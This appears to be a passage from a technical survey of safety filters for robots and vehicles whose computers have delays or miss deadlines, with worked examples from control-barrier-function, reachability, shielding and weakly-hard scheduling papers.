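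They then assumed that the car in front can change its speed by at most 2.5 m/s each second. Over the 1 s delay, its predicted speed can be wrong by at most 2.5 m/s, and its predicted position by at most ½ · 2.5 · 1² = 1.25 m. When the filter used the worst values in these ranges, the automated car stayed safe and kept slightly further back than necessary. The position error grows with the square of the delay, so with a delay of 2 s it could reach 5 m.

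#### A larger set for larger errors

A filter can also include a general allowance for errors. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) develops such a filter for controllers that set how fast a command changes. A limit on the command, such as maximum braking, can then have its own barrier function.

They require the filter's correction to exceed the usual barrier condition by

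μ(h)|b| + σ(h)|b|²,

where b measures how strongly the correction affects h. Both μ and σ shrink as h grows, so the extra term acts mainly near the boundary and hardly affects the controller deep inside the set.

Let δ be the largest change that prediction errors can cause in the controller's output. If δ is at most μ(0), the state stays in the original set. If δ is larger, the state may leave it but stays in the larger set where

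h − α⁻¹(−(μ(0) − δ)²/(4σ(h))) ≥ 0.

In their example, a car follows another with α(h) = h, μ(0) = 1 m/s³ and σ(h) = 0.1e^(−0.05h). If δ = 1.5 m/s³, the condition becomes

h + 0.625e^(0.05h) ≥ 0,

which holds for h ≥ −0.61. In this formula, h is a combined barrier function, the rate of change of the distance margin plus the margin itself. If it never falls below −0.61 m/s, a car that starts with enough distance will never be more than 0.61 m too close.

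This allowance grows quickly with the error. If δ doubles to 3 m/s³, the car may be up to 7 m too close.

The 0.61 m figure also depends on stronger braking than the car may have. The set for the command limit grows too, because its μ(0) is only 0.2. With δ = 1.5, the formula allows commands of up to 3.2 m/s², above the stated limit of 1.96 m/s². The figure still holds if that is a comfort limit the car can exceed, but the proof doesn't cover the car if its brakes cannot deliver more. To keep both the distance and the command within their original limits, δ must be at most 0.2.

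The extra term can also make the filter's problem impossible to solve. Even if some correction satisfies two barrier conditions together, there may be none that does once each condition includes an allowance for errors. Kiss and colleagues derive a test for whether both can be satisfied, which the designer has to carry out separately.

They then simulated a car at 20 m/s behind another at 14 m/s, with a true delay of 1.2 s and an assumed delay of 0.6 s. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, the 0.6 s error alone makes the predicted gap 3.6 m too long. The car broke the distance rule without the extra term, but stayed within both the distance and command limits when the term was included. This was a single simulated approach to a car at constant speed, so it doesn't show that the filter can generally tolerate a 50% error in the delay.

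### When the delay is unknown

On a new computer, the delay may be unknown at first. In *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation*, Kim, Daş and colleagues (2024) let the controller narrow down the delay while the machine runs. They assume the delay is constant and lies in a known interval.

The method compares the machine's recent motion with the model's prediction for each possible delay. It keeps the interval between the smallest and largest delays that still fit the data, within a bound on the estimation error, and discards the rest. The interval can therefore only shrink, and as it does, the filter needs a smaller allowance for prediction errors.

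In tests on the truck model with true delays from 0.1 to 0.5 s, an earlier version of the filter, with a fixed error bound of 2 s, kept h at 4.39 m on average. The adaptive version reduced this to 0.51 m, which let the truck follow more closely. The reduction is about 88%, although the paper's text gives 99.78%.

The interval of possible delays stops shrinking when the command is constant, because the motion is then the same whatever the delay. If a truck has cruised at a steady speed since it started, the interval may therefore still be wide when the truck first has to brake.

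A changing delay is a bigger problem. Suppose the method has narrowed the interval to between 0.45 and 0.55 s, and other programs then slow the computer until the delay is 0.7 s. The interval cannot widen again to include the true delay, so the filter uses an allowance that is too small. Kim and colleagues leave delays that vary over time to future work.

Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, avoid estimating the delay. Their filter looks several steps ahead, assumes that the command stays constant until then and requires

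h(later state) ≥ γh(present state), with γ between 0 and 1.

The designer only has to choose a horizon longer than the delay. In a simulation, the filter kept an object's position and speed within their limits when commands arrived one step late and the horizon was longer than one step. But the filter's prediction ignores the delay and assumes a constant command, while the filter computes a new command at every step. The proof for the simplified system therefore doesn't apply to the delayed one, so the evidence for safety under delay is the simulation.

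### Predicting the delay's effect or bounding it

If the delay is known, a filter can let a machine operate much closer to its limits than if only a bound on the delay is known. Suppose the truck's data are up to 0.5 s old, and its filter must allow for any motion in that time. At 20 m/s, the vehicle in front might be stationary and the truck might be accelerating at 2 m/s², so h could fall by 12 m before a new command takes effect. A filter that predicts the truck's motion and tracks the other vehicle's acceleration only has to allow for a sudden change in that acceleration. If the other vehicle starts to brake at 8 m/s², the filter needs a margin of 1 m.

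The truck simulations by Molnar and colleagues support the same conclusion. In a second set, they hid the front vehicle's plans from the controller and added a 0.25 s lag that its model did not include. The controller still kept to the distance rule with its imperfect prediction, while one that treated the whole delay as a disturbance broke the rule slightly despite using much larger commands.

But the prediction depends on the delay staying at its assumed value. If the computer takes 0.2 s longer than expected while the truck is closing at 10 m/s, the gap will be 2 m shorter than predicted when the command takes effect. The gap will also be shorter than predicted if someone moves the software to a slower computer without updating the assumed delay. A bound still holds in these cases if it is large enough. *A Data-Driven Krasovskii-Based Approach for Safety Controller Design* (Akbarzadeh,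 Ashoori and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting bounds on disturbances above the best available estimate.

#### Making the delay constant

A designer who knows only an upper bound on the delay can make the delay constant by having the computer store each command until a fixed time after the measurement. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) does this in a filter for a spacecraft approaching a target. The filter has up to T seconds to compute a command, and it waits if it finishes early. As long as no computation takes longer than T, every command takes effect exactly T seconds after the measurement.

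Their filter does not predict the state. Instead, each new command has to meet the barrier condition with room to spare, because this room shrinks as the spacecraft moves. While the filter computes, it can shrink by at most bT for the new command, which must then stay safe through the next computation, costing up to aT more. With a small reserve κ, the required margin δ must satisfy

(a + b)T + κ < δ < δ_max,

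where δ_max is the largest margin that the thrusters can provide everywhere in the safe set. (This δ is a margin, unlike the error bound in the previous formula.)

In the example, a = b = 0.134, κ = 0.001 and δ_max = 0.0163, so T must be less than 57 ms. Ogri and colleagues use 50 ms. If the same spacecraft and software had a computer that needed 60 ms, no margin δ would satisfy the condition and the proof would not apply.

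One simulated spacecraft approach lasted 120 seconds and began almost on the boundary of the safe set. A filter without the extra margin violated the barrier condition for part of the approach, but the spacecraft stayed in the set. A test that only recorded whether the spacecraft left the set would have missed the violation. With the extra margin, the filter met the condition throughout.

The filter can also save computing time. A standard version computes a new command every 50 ms, or 2,401 times during the approach. Ogri and colleagues' version computes one only when the safety margin runs low or the current command differs too much from the main controller's command. It needed 142 computations, only four of which were triggered by a low safety margin. This reduces the load on a small processor, but each computation still has to finish within T. Ogri and colleagues have not yet extended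 the method to latency that varies over time or tested it on hardware.

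## Computing the safe set of a robot that can react only at intervals

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set from a robot's dynamics, so the designer doesn't have to guess a barrier function. But it assumes that the controller measures the state and adjusts its command at every instant. If the robot can change its command only a few times a second, a filter built on this set can let the robot crash even with a perfect model and perfect sensors.

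*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) demonstrates this with a small simulated robot that has to cross a 2 m by 5.6 m enclosure containing four round obstacles, each 20 cm across. The robot drives at a constant 0.3 m/s and can steer at up to 0.75 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 40 cm. A disturbance can push it in any direction at up to 0.03 m/s. Borquez treats the robot as a point and allows for its body by enlarging the obstacles by 17 cm on every side.

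### The game between controller and disturbance

The robot's state x consists of two position coordinates and a heading θ. Let l(x) be the distance to the nearest enlarged obstacle or wall, with negative values inside it. The method treats the drive as a game in which the controller tries to keep the smallest distance along the path as large as possible, while the disturbance tries to make it as small as possible. The value function V is the smallest distance that results when both play perfectly until a final time T:

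V(x, t) = min over disturbances, max over controls, of the smallest l(x(s)) for t ≤ s ≤ T.

If V is positive, the controller can avoid every obstacle whatever the disturbance does. The states where V ≤ 0 form the unsafe tube.

In this game, the disturbance can respond instantly to the controller's command. Bansal and colleagues explain that a guarantee has to cover whichever possible disturbance happens to be worst for the chosen commands, even though real wind does not react to steering.

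The value function satisfies

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, with H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d),

and V = l at time T. Here f gives the robot's motion, and ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the robot moves. H is this rate under the best steering and the worst push. The term l − V ensures that V never exceeds the present distance, because the closest approach cannot be farther away than the robot is now. Where V is less than l, the closest approach still lies ahead, and V stays constant along the path as long as both sides play perfectly. A solver starts with V = l at time T and works backwards until V stops changing.

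For this robot, with subscripts for the slopes of V,

H = 0.3(V_x cos θ + V_y sin θ) + 0.75|V_θ| − 0.03√(V_x² + V_y²).

The second term means the best controller turns as hard as it can in whichever direction raises V. The third means the worst disturbance pushes straight towards lower values of V.

Suppose the robot heads straight for the centre of a single obstacle, with no disturbance, and the enlarged obstacle has a radius of 27 cm. The robot just clears the enlarged obstacle if it starts its sharpest turn √((0.40 + 0.27)² − 0.40²) = 0.54 m from the centre. The tube therefore extends 27 cm in front of the enlarged obstacle.

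#### The cost of another variable

Borquez computed V on a grid of 101 by 281 positions, spaced 2 cm apart, and 181 headings, spaced 2° apart, for a total of 5.1 million points. Each additional variable multiplies this number. If the robot could also change its speed, a grid with 100 speeds would have 514 million points. With six variables at a similar resolution, there would be about 5 trillion points, and storing a four-byte value for each would take 20 terabytes.

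Neural networks can approximate the solution without a grid. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues present a learned safety filter for a 36-variable model of a walking robot and test it on two four-legged robots. Because the network's solution is only approximate, the proof of safety does not automatically carry over.

### A filter that intervenes too late

The simplest filter of this kind passes on the main controller's commands while V is positive and switches to the best steering when V reaches zero. With continuous control, the robot never enters the tube. But if the robot updates its command every 0.2 s, it can be just outside the tube at one update and 6 cm inside at the next. By then, the filter may be unable to prevent a collision.

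Engineers often add a safety margin chosen by hand. Borquez instead calculates which states could lead into the tube within one update period. The filter does not know what the main controller will do in that time, so the calculation assumes that it steers towards danger. It uses the same equation, with the original tube as the region to avoid, a time horizon of one period, and

H = min over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

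In 0.2 s, the robot can move at most 6.6 cm and turn at most 9°, which limits how far the tube grows. The filter takes over as soon as the robot is inside the enlarged tube.

To test the filter, Borquez used a main controller that steers for the goal and ignores the obstacles. The simulated robot knew its exact state, and each filter made 100 runs at each update period:

| Update period | Safe runs, original tube | Safe runs, enlarged tube | Median depth of collisions, original tube | Median depth of collisions, enlarged tube |
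|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 | 15.7 mm | 7.5 mm |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 | 27.8 mm | 5.7 mm |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 | 35.7 mm | 16.3 mm |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 | 46.1 mm | 12.1 mm |

The depths with the original tube roughly match those expected from late intervention. On average, the robot crosses the tube's edge half a period before the next update. In the head-on case above, a robot that starts its turn half a period late would cut 12, 24, 36 and 47 mm into the enlarged obstacle for the four periods.

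### Why the enlarged tube still allows collisions

Borquez's paper includes a proposition that the enlarged tube guarantees safety when commands change only at intervals, but between 14 and 33 of every 100 runs still ended in a collision. The proof shows that the robot is outside the original tube when the filter takes over. It then assumes that the best steering can keep the robot out, which is true only if the steering can change at every instant. In the simulation, the robot must hold even the filter's commands for a whole period. In 0.4 s of full turning, its heading changes by 17°, so a turn away from one obstacle can take it too close to another before the next update. Borquez acknowledges this limitation and concludes that the method improves safety without guaranteeing it.

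Numerical error may also contribute. With the enlarged tube, the median collision is 6 to 16 mm deep, less than the 20 mm between grid points.

The robot had more safe runs with longer periods, which seems to contradict the rule that slower reactions never enlarge the safe set. Borquez's likely explanation is that a longer period enlarges the tube more, and the main controller, which is not actually adversarial, uses up only part of the added margin. The rest helps cover the gap in the proof. A robot that updates every 0.1 s could also use the 0.4 s tube, so the result does not justify choosing a slower computer.

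### Counting on held commands from the start

Mitchell, Chen and Oishi (2012), in *Ensuring Safety of Nonlinear Sampled Data Systems through Reachability (Extended Version)*, had already described a method without this gap. They compute the unsafe set for a controller that observes the state once per period and holds its command in between:

1. For each of a finite number of commands, find the states from which holding that command for one period leads to failure.
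2. Keep only the states that appear in all of these sets. From them, every available command fails within one period.
3. Treat the result as the new region to avoid, and repeat until it stops growing.
4. Enlarge the final set by one period in which the command may be anything.

The main controller may issue any command while the system is outside the enlarged set. In the added border, the filter allows only commands that leave the system at least as safe at the next observation, and the construction ensures that such a command always exists. Borquez's enlargement corresponds to step 4. Because steps 1 to 3 already account for held commands, the proof also covers the rescue.

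In one example, an object must keep its position between −4.5 and 4.5 and its speed below 2. Its acceleration is cos(2πx)·u, where x is its position and u is the command. The cosine changes sign every 0.5 units of position, so a command that brakes the object in one stretch speeds it up in the next. With continuous control, the safe set covers most of the permitted region, but it shrinks as the time between control updates grows from 0.1 to 1.0. At a speed of 2 and an update period of 0.3, the object travels 0.6 between updates, so it can go from braking to accelerating before the controller can change the command.

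The method can be too cautious. Mitchell and colleagues give an example in which it marks states as unsafe although the system could escape from them. They also warn that their software does not preserve the guarantee, because its numerical approximations may err in either direction. They chose it because it was convenient and had proved accurate in practice. The method also needs a grid, so it suits small models. A journal version by Mitchell, Kaynama and colleagues (2013) adds an implementation based on ellipsoids, which handles many more variables but only for linear dynamics.

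### How latency lengthens the enlargement

Neither calculation includes latency, but the enlargement can account for it. The robot must stay out of the tube until a rescuing command can take effect, so the enlargement must be computed over the whole reaction time, P + L, instead of one period.

With P = 0.2 s and L = 0.15 s, Borquez's robot could travel up to 11.6 cm before a rescue begins, compared with 6.6 cm without latency. If an observation may be lost, but never two in a row, the horizon grows to 0.55 s and the distance to 18 cm.

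The filter can recover most of this distance by predicting the state, as in the last section. The disturbance is then the only uncertainty during the first 0.15 s, and it can move the robot by at most 4.5 mm. If the filter applies the one-period enlargement to the predicted state, it must allow for about 7.1 cm in total. This works only if the latency is known and the original tube allows for commands held for a whole period.

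### The longest delay each state can bear

If a machine has a finite number of states and actions, the effect of latency can be calculated exactly. A safety filter for such a model is often called a shield. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) computes shields for observations that arrive up to δ steps late. The shield takes an old state and the δ actions chosen since then, and allows a new action only if the system can stay safe whatever the environment has done since that state.

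With three possible actions and a delay of δ steps, each state has 3^δ possible sequences of pending actions, so the problem grows quickly with the delay. Their algorithm solves the game without delay first, then for a delay of one step, then two, and so on. A state that is lost at one delay is also lost at every longer one, so the algorithm can discard it before continuing.

The calculation also gives each state a controllability value, the longest delay at which the system can still be kept safe from there. These values would show which states become unsafe when a controller moves to a slower computer. When the shield has to replace an action, it can choose the one that leads to the highest average controllability. It can also maximise robustness, the number of steps to the nearest unsafe state. Cano Córdoba (2025) proves in *Towards Responsible AI* that the two measures can differ by any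 amount; for example, a state can be a few steps from an unsafe state and still tolerate a very long delay.

#### Tests in a driving simulator

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in the driving simulator CARLA. In one scenario, two cars approach an intersection without traffic lights, and the shielded car's observations of the other car are delayed. The model represents each car's distance to the intersection in steps of 2 m and its speed in steps of 1 m/s, which makes about 1.1 million states. Each car can accelerate, brake or coast. A time step lasts 0.5 s, so the tested delays of zero to three steps range from 0 to 1.5 s.

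No collisions occurred in any of the situations tested. With longer delays, the shield made the car brake earlier. It also switched on and off several times during an approach, because it guarded against the worst behaviour of the other car, which often did not occur.

In the second scenario, pedestrians near a crosswalk can move 1 m per step. With a delay of three steps, a pedestrian may be 3 m closer than in the last observation. The shield again prevented every violation of its safety rule, but sometimes no action was provably safe under the coarse model, and the guarantee did not cover those moments.

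Computing the shield for the intersection took 13 s for a delay of one step, 48 s for two and 167 s for three. The time grew by a factor of about 3.6 per step, slightly faster than the number of pending sequences grew. Shorter time steps would describe the delay more precisely, but the same latency would span more steps, so the computation would take much longer.

The driver in these tests was a more reckless version of CARLA's standard driving program, not a learned controller. As with other safety filters, the guarantee does not depend on the driver.

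In a simpler test of how delay affects performance, a robot collected treasures on a grid while avoiding a child who chased it. With a shield that maximised robustness, the robot's average score fell from 42.5 without delay to 26.8 with a delay of three steps, and the shield's interventions rose from 91 to 122 in 2,000 steps.

### Delay as an opponent

A delay can also vary continuously, which makes the worst pattern hard to guess. In *Towards cyber-physical systems robust to communication delays*, Deka, Lee and Tomlin (2021) let the opponent in the game choose the delay at every moment, up to a known maximum. They consider pairs of machines that exchange their states, such as two robot arms, one of which copies the other's movements.

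The difficulty is that a delayed system depends on its past, while the game's equation uses only the present state. Deka and colleagues therefore approximate the old state by

x(t − d) ≈ x(t) − d·x′(t),

where d is the delay and x′ the rate of change. They bound the error of this approximation and treat it as another disturbance. A controller that withstands every delay and every error in the approximate game then also works on the real system.

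In their example, the goal is to match the positions of two moving masses. Without delay, the difference between them dies out, but with delays of up to 0.25 s it oscillates more and more. The controller computed from the game stopped the oscillation in simulation. For delays of up to 0.5 s, they also computed the set of states from which this controller brings the difference below a fixed limit within 10 s. The set was smaller when the initial delay was longer.

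The worst delays were almost constant, and the masses took nearly twice as long to settle under a constant delay as under one that rose and fell. The controller has to know the current delay, for example from timestamps. The method has been demonstrated only in simulation, and the goal was to bring two machines together rather than avoid obstacles.

### When the robot does not know its exact state

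The calculation for Borquez's first robot assumed that its exact position was known. A real robot has to estimate its position from noisy measurements, and may already be inside the tube when its estimate is still outside. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) includes the estimate and its uncertainty in the game's state. The opponent can then choose misleading measurements, up to κ standard deviations from their expected values. The calculation also enlarges each obstacle by κ standard deviations of the position error.

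With κ = 3 and two position coordinates, a robot that the method classes as safe is clear of the obstacle with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−9/2), or 98.9%, if the errors follow a normal distribution and the robot estimates their size correctly. This probability applies to each instant separately, so the probability of a collision at some point during a run can be higher than 1.1%.

They simulated a steered robot like the one above, but faster and with a position sensor that became less accurate with distance. Each filter made 2,000 runs:

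| Filter | Runs with a collision | Share of time the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Tube for an exactly known state | 61.3% | 19% |
| The same, with a fixed margin for typical uncertainty | 0.15% | 29% |
| The same, with a fixed margin for the largest uncertainty | 0% | 49% |
| Estimation-aware tube | 0% | 29% |

The new tube was as safe as the largest fixed margin and intervened much less. But the smaller fixed margin did almost as well with a far simpler calculation, and three collisions in 2,000 runs are too few to show a clear difference.

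In a harder test, a robot had to escape a pursuer using deliberately poor measurements. The new filter reduced collisions from 24–30% of runs to 0.1–2.5%. The region it classed as unsafe was on average 14 to 37 times as large as the one computed without uncertainty, so it intervened in more than 90% of runs.

Including the uncertainty raises the number of state variables from three to nine, which is too many for a grid, so Paudel and Borquez trained a neural network to approximate V. Where they could compare it with a grid solution, the network classed 4% to 8.5% of the unsafe tube as safe. The 98.9% figure assumes an exact solution, so it does not account for this error. The model also assumes continuous measurements, whereas a robot with a slow camera becomes less certain of its position between images.

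### One filter for several walking controllers

A tube depends on how well the robot follows its commands, so a new controller may require a new calculation. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) avoids this for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. A planner sends the robot a forward speed and a turn rate, and a walking controller moves the legs to match them. Lin and colleagues leave the legs out of their simple model, which follows the planner's commands, and treat any deviation as a disturbance. A slippery floor or a poor walking controller then only makes the disturbance larger.

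While the robot walks, the filter uses the robot's recent movements to estimate a bound on the disturbance. A neural network computes an approximate value function from this bound and a laser scan of the surroundings. When a command would be unsafe, the filter replaces it with the closest safe one. An earlier method, Agile But Safe, requires retraining its safety controller whenever the walking controller changes.

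Lin and colleagues combined the filter with learned and conventional walking controllers without retraining it. They report that the filter kept the robot safe in narrow corridors, on rough ground, near moving obstacles and when a person tried to steer the robot into a collision.

The same approach could account for some effects of a slower computer. If the legs respond late, the robot deviates more from its commands and the estimated disturbance grows. A late laser scan would not increase the estimate, because the robot could follow its commands perfectly while the filter used outdated obstacle data. The estimate also comes from past movements, so it may be too low when the robot first steps onto ice or its computer suddenly slows down. A worst-case bound would have to include such changes in advance.

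## A model race car whose computer misses deadlines

A safety filter usually shares a computer with the controller it checks, so the time each check takes adds to the delay the filter is meant to guard against. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) tested such a filter on a model race car and measured how often its checks ran late.

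The car is a tenth the size of a real one. It carries a laser scanner, a stereo camera and an Nvidia Jetson TX2 computer, and sends a steering command every 50 ms. Its software runs on ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a program will run.

The team used three controllers, all of which steer while the car holds a constant speed:

- a path follower, which tracks the centre line and ignores obstacles;
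- a gap follower, which steers for the widest gap it can see;
- a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands, trained to imitate a path follower on a simulated track without obstacles.

### The check and the fallback

The filter follows the Simplex design. An unverified controller drives the car, and a simpler safety controller takes over when a switching rule detects danger, much as a driving instructor can brake for a student. The rule works like this:

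1. Assume that the car holds the proposed steering command for the next second.
2. Compute a chain of boxes that contains every position the car could reach in that time.
3. If a box touches a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, hand over to the safety controller.

The original controller gets the car back after 30 safe proposals in a row, or 1.5 s.

The checker can produce a valid answer early and then improve it. It begins with ten boxes that each cover 0.1 s. These contain every position the car can reach, but also many it cannot. If time remains, the checker halves the time step and repeats the calculation with smaller boxes. It stops when it estimates that the next pass would exceed the allowed time, normally 25 ms.

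The proof covers the boxes but not the whole system. Model predictive shielding, described in the first section, confirms in advance that its fallback will work. This checker tests only the proposed command, so a collision may already be unavoidable when it hands over to the safety controller. That controller is an unverified gap follower with a top speed of 0.3 m/s that stops within 0.5 m of an obstacle. The checker also assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction, which is not the worst case.

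### The time each check takes

A 25 ms check takes half of the control cycle. At 1.5 m/s, the car travels almost 4 cm during the check. The calculation starts from the measured position and assumes that the new command takes effect immediately, so a worst-case bound would have to add this distance.

If the controller needs more than the remaining 25 ms, the designer has to lengthen the cycle. Adding 25 ms to both the update period and the latency adds 50 ms to the reaction time, in which the car travels another 7.5 cm. A shorter check would save time, but its larger boxes would cause more false alarms.

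Musau and colleagues timed the checks in 30 one-minute trials per setting. At 1 m/s they found:

| Computer | Time allowed | Average time | Longest check, averaged over trials | Checks that ran late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson TX2 on the car | 10 ms | 5.6 ms | 14.4 ms | 1.61% |
| Jetson TX2 on the car | 25 ms | 9.4 ms | 31.6 ms | 0.03% |
| Laptop, simulated car | 10 ms | 6.9 ms | 11.1 ms | 0.27% |
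| Laptop, simulated car | 25 ms | 14.9 ms | 28.4 ms | 2.83% |

The 31.6 ms in the table is the average of 30 maxima whose standard deviation is 17.8 ms, so at least one check must have taken more than 41 ms.

The TX2 looks faster than the laptop because the real track was narrower. A pass ends as soon as a box touches a wall, which happened often on a track about 2 m across at its widest. On a wider track, the TX2 would take longer over each check and might miss deadlines more often.

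The percentage of late checks also doesn't show whether they come singly or in a row. At 20 checks a second, a rate of 0.03% means about 11 late checks in 30 minutes. If each one delays a command by a full cycle, a car moving at 1 m/s travels an extra 5 cm each time. If all 11 came in a row, the car would travel 55 cm without a new command.

### Collisions and false alarms

The team counted collisions in simulation, at three speeds, with two or three cars on the track, and with and without obstacles. Each controller made 60 one-minute runs without the filter and 60 with it:

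| Controller | Runs with a collision, no filter | Runs with a collision, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 | 0 |
| Gap follower | 6 | 10 |
| Neural network | 41 | 12 |

The filter made the gap follower less safe overall. With the filter on, the gap follower collided ten times, all at 0.5 m/s with two cars on the track, a setting where it had no collisions without the filter. Musau and colleagues write that collisions fell for this controller too, and do not explain the exception.

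The remaining collisions disappeared when the checker looked much further ahead than one second, but the safety controller then drove far more of the time. The simulation may understate the effect of delay. It ran at about 0.61 times real speed, so a 25 ms check took only about 15 ms of simulated time.

False alarms increased when the checker allowed for model mismatch. In a further set of simulations, the team let the parameters of the car's model vary by up to a given percentage and recorded how much of the time the neural network stayed in control:

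| Allowed parameter error | Network in control, exact position known | Network in control, position estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

The simulated car did not change, so most of the additional interventions were unnecessary. Wider parameter ranges produce larger boxes, which touch a wall sooner. As the ranges widened from 0% to 45%, the total area of the boxes grew 16-fold with an exact position and 240-fold with an estimated one. Allowing for old sensor data would also enlarge the boxes.

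### Limits on missed deadlines

The jitter margin in the section on balancing requires every command to arrive by a deadline. A weakly-hard rule instead allows the computer to miss at most m deadlines in any K consecutive cycles. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2021) also considers rules that limit the number of misses in a row.

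The designer has to decide what the motor and the computer do after a missed deadline. The motor can hold the last command or receive a command of zero. The computer can abandon the late computation, or finish it and skip the next one.

The pendulum from the earlier sections shows why the pattern of misses matters. Suppose it is at rest at a lean of 0.1 rad, its computer sends a command every 50 ms, and the motor receives zero after a miss. The motor can recover the pendulum from resting leans below 0.153 rad. Each missed cycle multiplies the tendency to fall by e^(3.13 × 0.05) = 1.17. The pendulum is then as hard to recover as from a resting lean of

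- 0.117 rad after one miss;
- 0.137 rad after two in a row;
- 0.160 rad after three in a row, which is too much for the motor.

After two misses, the pendulum needs several on-time commands to recover. One cycle at full torque only lowers the value from 0.137 to 0.134, and another miss would raise it to 0.157. Eight cycles at full torque bring it back below 0.1, so the pendulum can survive two misses in any ten cycles indefinitely.

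The same calculation gives the largest resting lean from which the best possible controller can recover under other rules:

| Misses allowed in any ten cycles | Largest recoverable lean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.153 rad |
| 1 | 0.125 rad |
| 2 | 0.101 rad |
| 3 | 0.080 rad |

Holding the last command would work better while the motor is pushing the pendulum upright, because a missed deadline then has almost no effect. But if a gust has just reversed the lean, the motor may be pushing at full torque in the direction of the fall. In that case, a pendulum starting from 0.1 rad can recover from one miss but not two.

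Tolerating some missed deadlines can free computing time for other safety measures. In an example from *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a processor runs its control computation twice and compares the results to detect hardware errors. Correcting an error takes another run, which makes the command late, so the processor can use this protection only if the controller tolerates some misses, such as two in ten.

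### Storing old commands in the state

After a missed deadline, a car's motion depends on an earlier command as well as on its position and heading, so engineers add that command to the state. *Safety Analysis of Embedded Controllers under Implementation Platform Timing Uncertainties* (Hobbs, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) does this for a model car of the same type, driving along a straight line at 6.5 m/s with a 20 ms cycle.

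Let y be the car's distance from the line in metres, θ its heading error in radians and u the steering command in force. In each cycle,

y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.13θ(t) + 0.0256u(t),

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.394u(t).

If the computer meets its deadline, the next command is

u(t+1) = −0.294y(t) − 0.440θ(t).

(The paper prints this rule without the minus signs, and that version would steer the car away from the line.) After a missed deadline, u(t+1) is either u(t) or zero. The enlarged state is (y, θ, u), and each cycle multiplies it by one of two matrices, depending on whether the computer meets its deadline.

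If the computer lets a late computation finish, the state must also include the old measurement that computation started from. Liang and colleagues store several past commands because a late command may take effect more than one cycle after its deadline.

Suppose the car starts 10 cm from the line with its wheels straight. If it misses only its first deadline, it makes the same manoeuvre 20 ms later and is at most 0.7 cm from where it would otherwise have been. Missing the first two deadlines raises this maximum deviation to 1.3 cm, and missing the first three raises it to 2.0 cm. If the car may deviate by up to 1 cm, it can therefore miss the first deadline but not the first two.

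### From missed deadlines to a safe set

A worst-case bound has to cover every permitted pattern of misses. Over 150 cycles there are up to 2¹⁵⁰ patterns, too many to try. Hobbs and colleagues follow every pattern for a short stretch, such as 16 cycles, enclose the resulting states in boxes, and continue from the boxes. They keep a separate box for each current number of consecutive misses, so that the next stretch cannot break the rule. The boxes include states the car cannot reach, so the method may overestimate the deviation but never underestimates it.

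For the car starting 10 cm from the line, the bound on its deviation was 0.70 cm if its computer never misses two deadlines in a row, and 1.69 cm if it may miss two in a row but not three. The car is stable in both cases, so a stability test alone would not have revealed the difference. Missing the first two deadlines causes a deviation of 1.3 cm, which breaks the 1 cm limit. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a bound above 1 cm does not by itself prove that any pattern of misses breaks the limit.

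They describe this controller as sending zero after a missed deadline, but their bounds fit one that holds its last command. If the controller sends zero and misses every other deadline, starting with the first, their equations put the car up to 2.4 cm from its ideal position, more than three times their bound for single misses.

If the car deviates from its ideal path by at most D, it is safe wherever that path stays more than D away from every obstacle. In this model, D is proportional to the car's starting distance from the line. To keep the deviation within 1 cm, the car must start within 14 cm of the line if it never misses two deadlines in a row, but within 5.9 cm if it may miss two in a row.

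Hobbs and colleagues also computed bounds for three other systems with up to three misses in a row. The first two state variables started at 10 and any others at zero, in each model's own units:

| System | Cycle | Bound, last command held | Bound, zero sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical circuit | 100 ms | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Power steering motor | 10 µs | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| Aircraft pitch control | 100 ms | 82.4 | 161.6 |
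| Model car | 20 ms | 6.01 | No result within an hour |

Across 100 starting states per system, with up to two missed deadlines in a row, holding the last command always gave the lowest bound for the car and the aircraft. For the steering motor, a zero command always gave the lowest bound, though holding the last command usually matched it. Letting a late computation finish was never best. None of the four systems is unstable without control, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest that finishing late computations may be more useful for systems that are.

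### Nonlinear systems

Two matrices cannot describe a system whose dynamics are nonlinear. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *SAW*, present a tool for such systems that assumes a zero command after each miss. It divides the constraint set into small cells and then proceeds as follows:

1. For each cell, find all the cells the system could reach in one cycle, with and without a miss.
2. Follow these links for K cycles, through every pattern with at most m misses, and discard the cells from which some pattern leaves the constraint set.
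3. Discard every cell from which the system could be in a discarded cell after K cycles, and repeat until no more drop out.

From the remaining cells, the system stays within its constraints forever, so they form an inner approximation of the safe set for this controller.

In one example, an object's position and speed must both stay between −3 and 3, and the computer may miss up to two deadlines in any five. Of the 2,500 cells that make up this constraint set, 1,908 passed the test over five cycles and 1,622 remained at the end, so the certified set covers 65% of the constraint set. Some of the discarded cells may be safe, because the tool treats a cell as reachable even if the system could only touch its edge.

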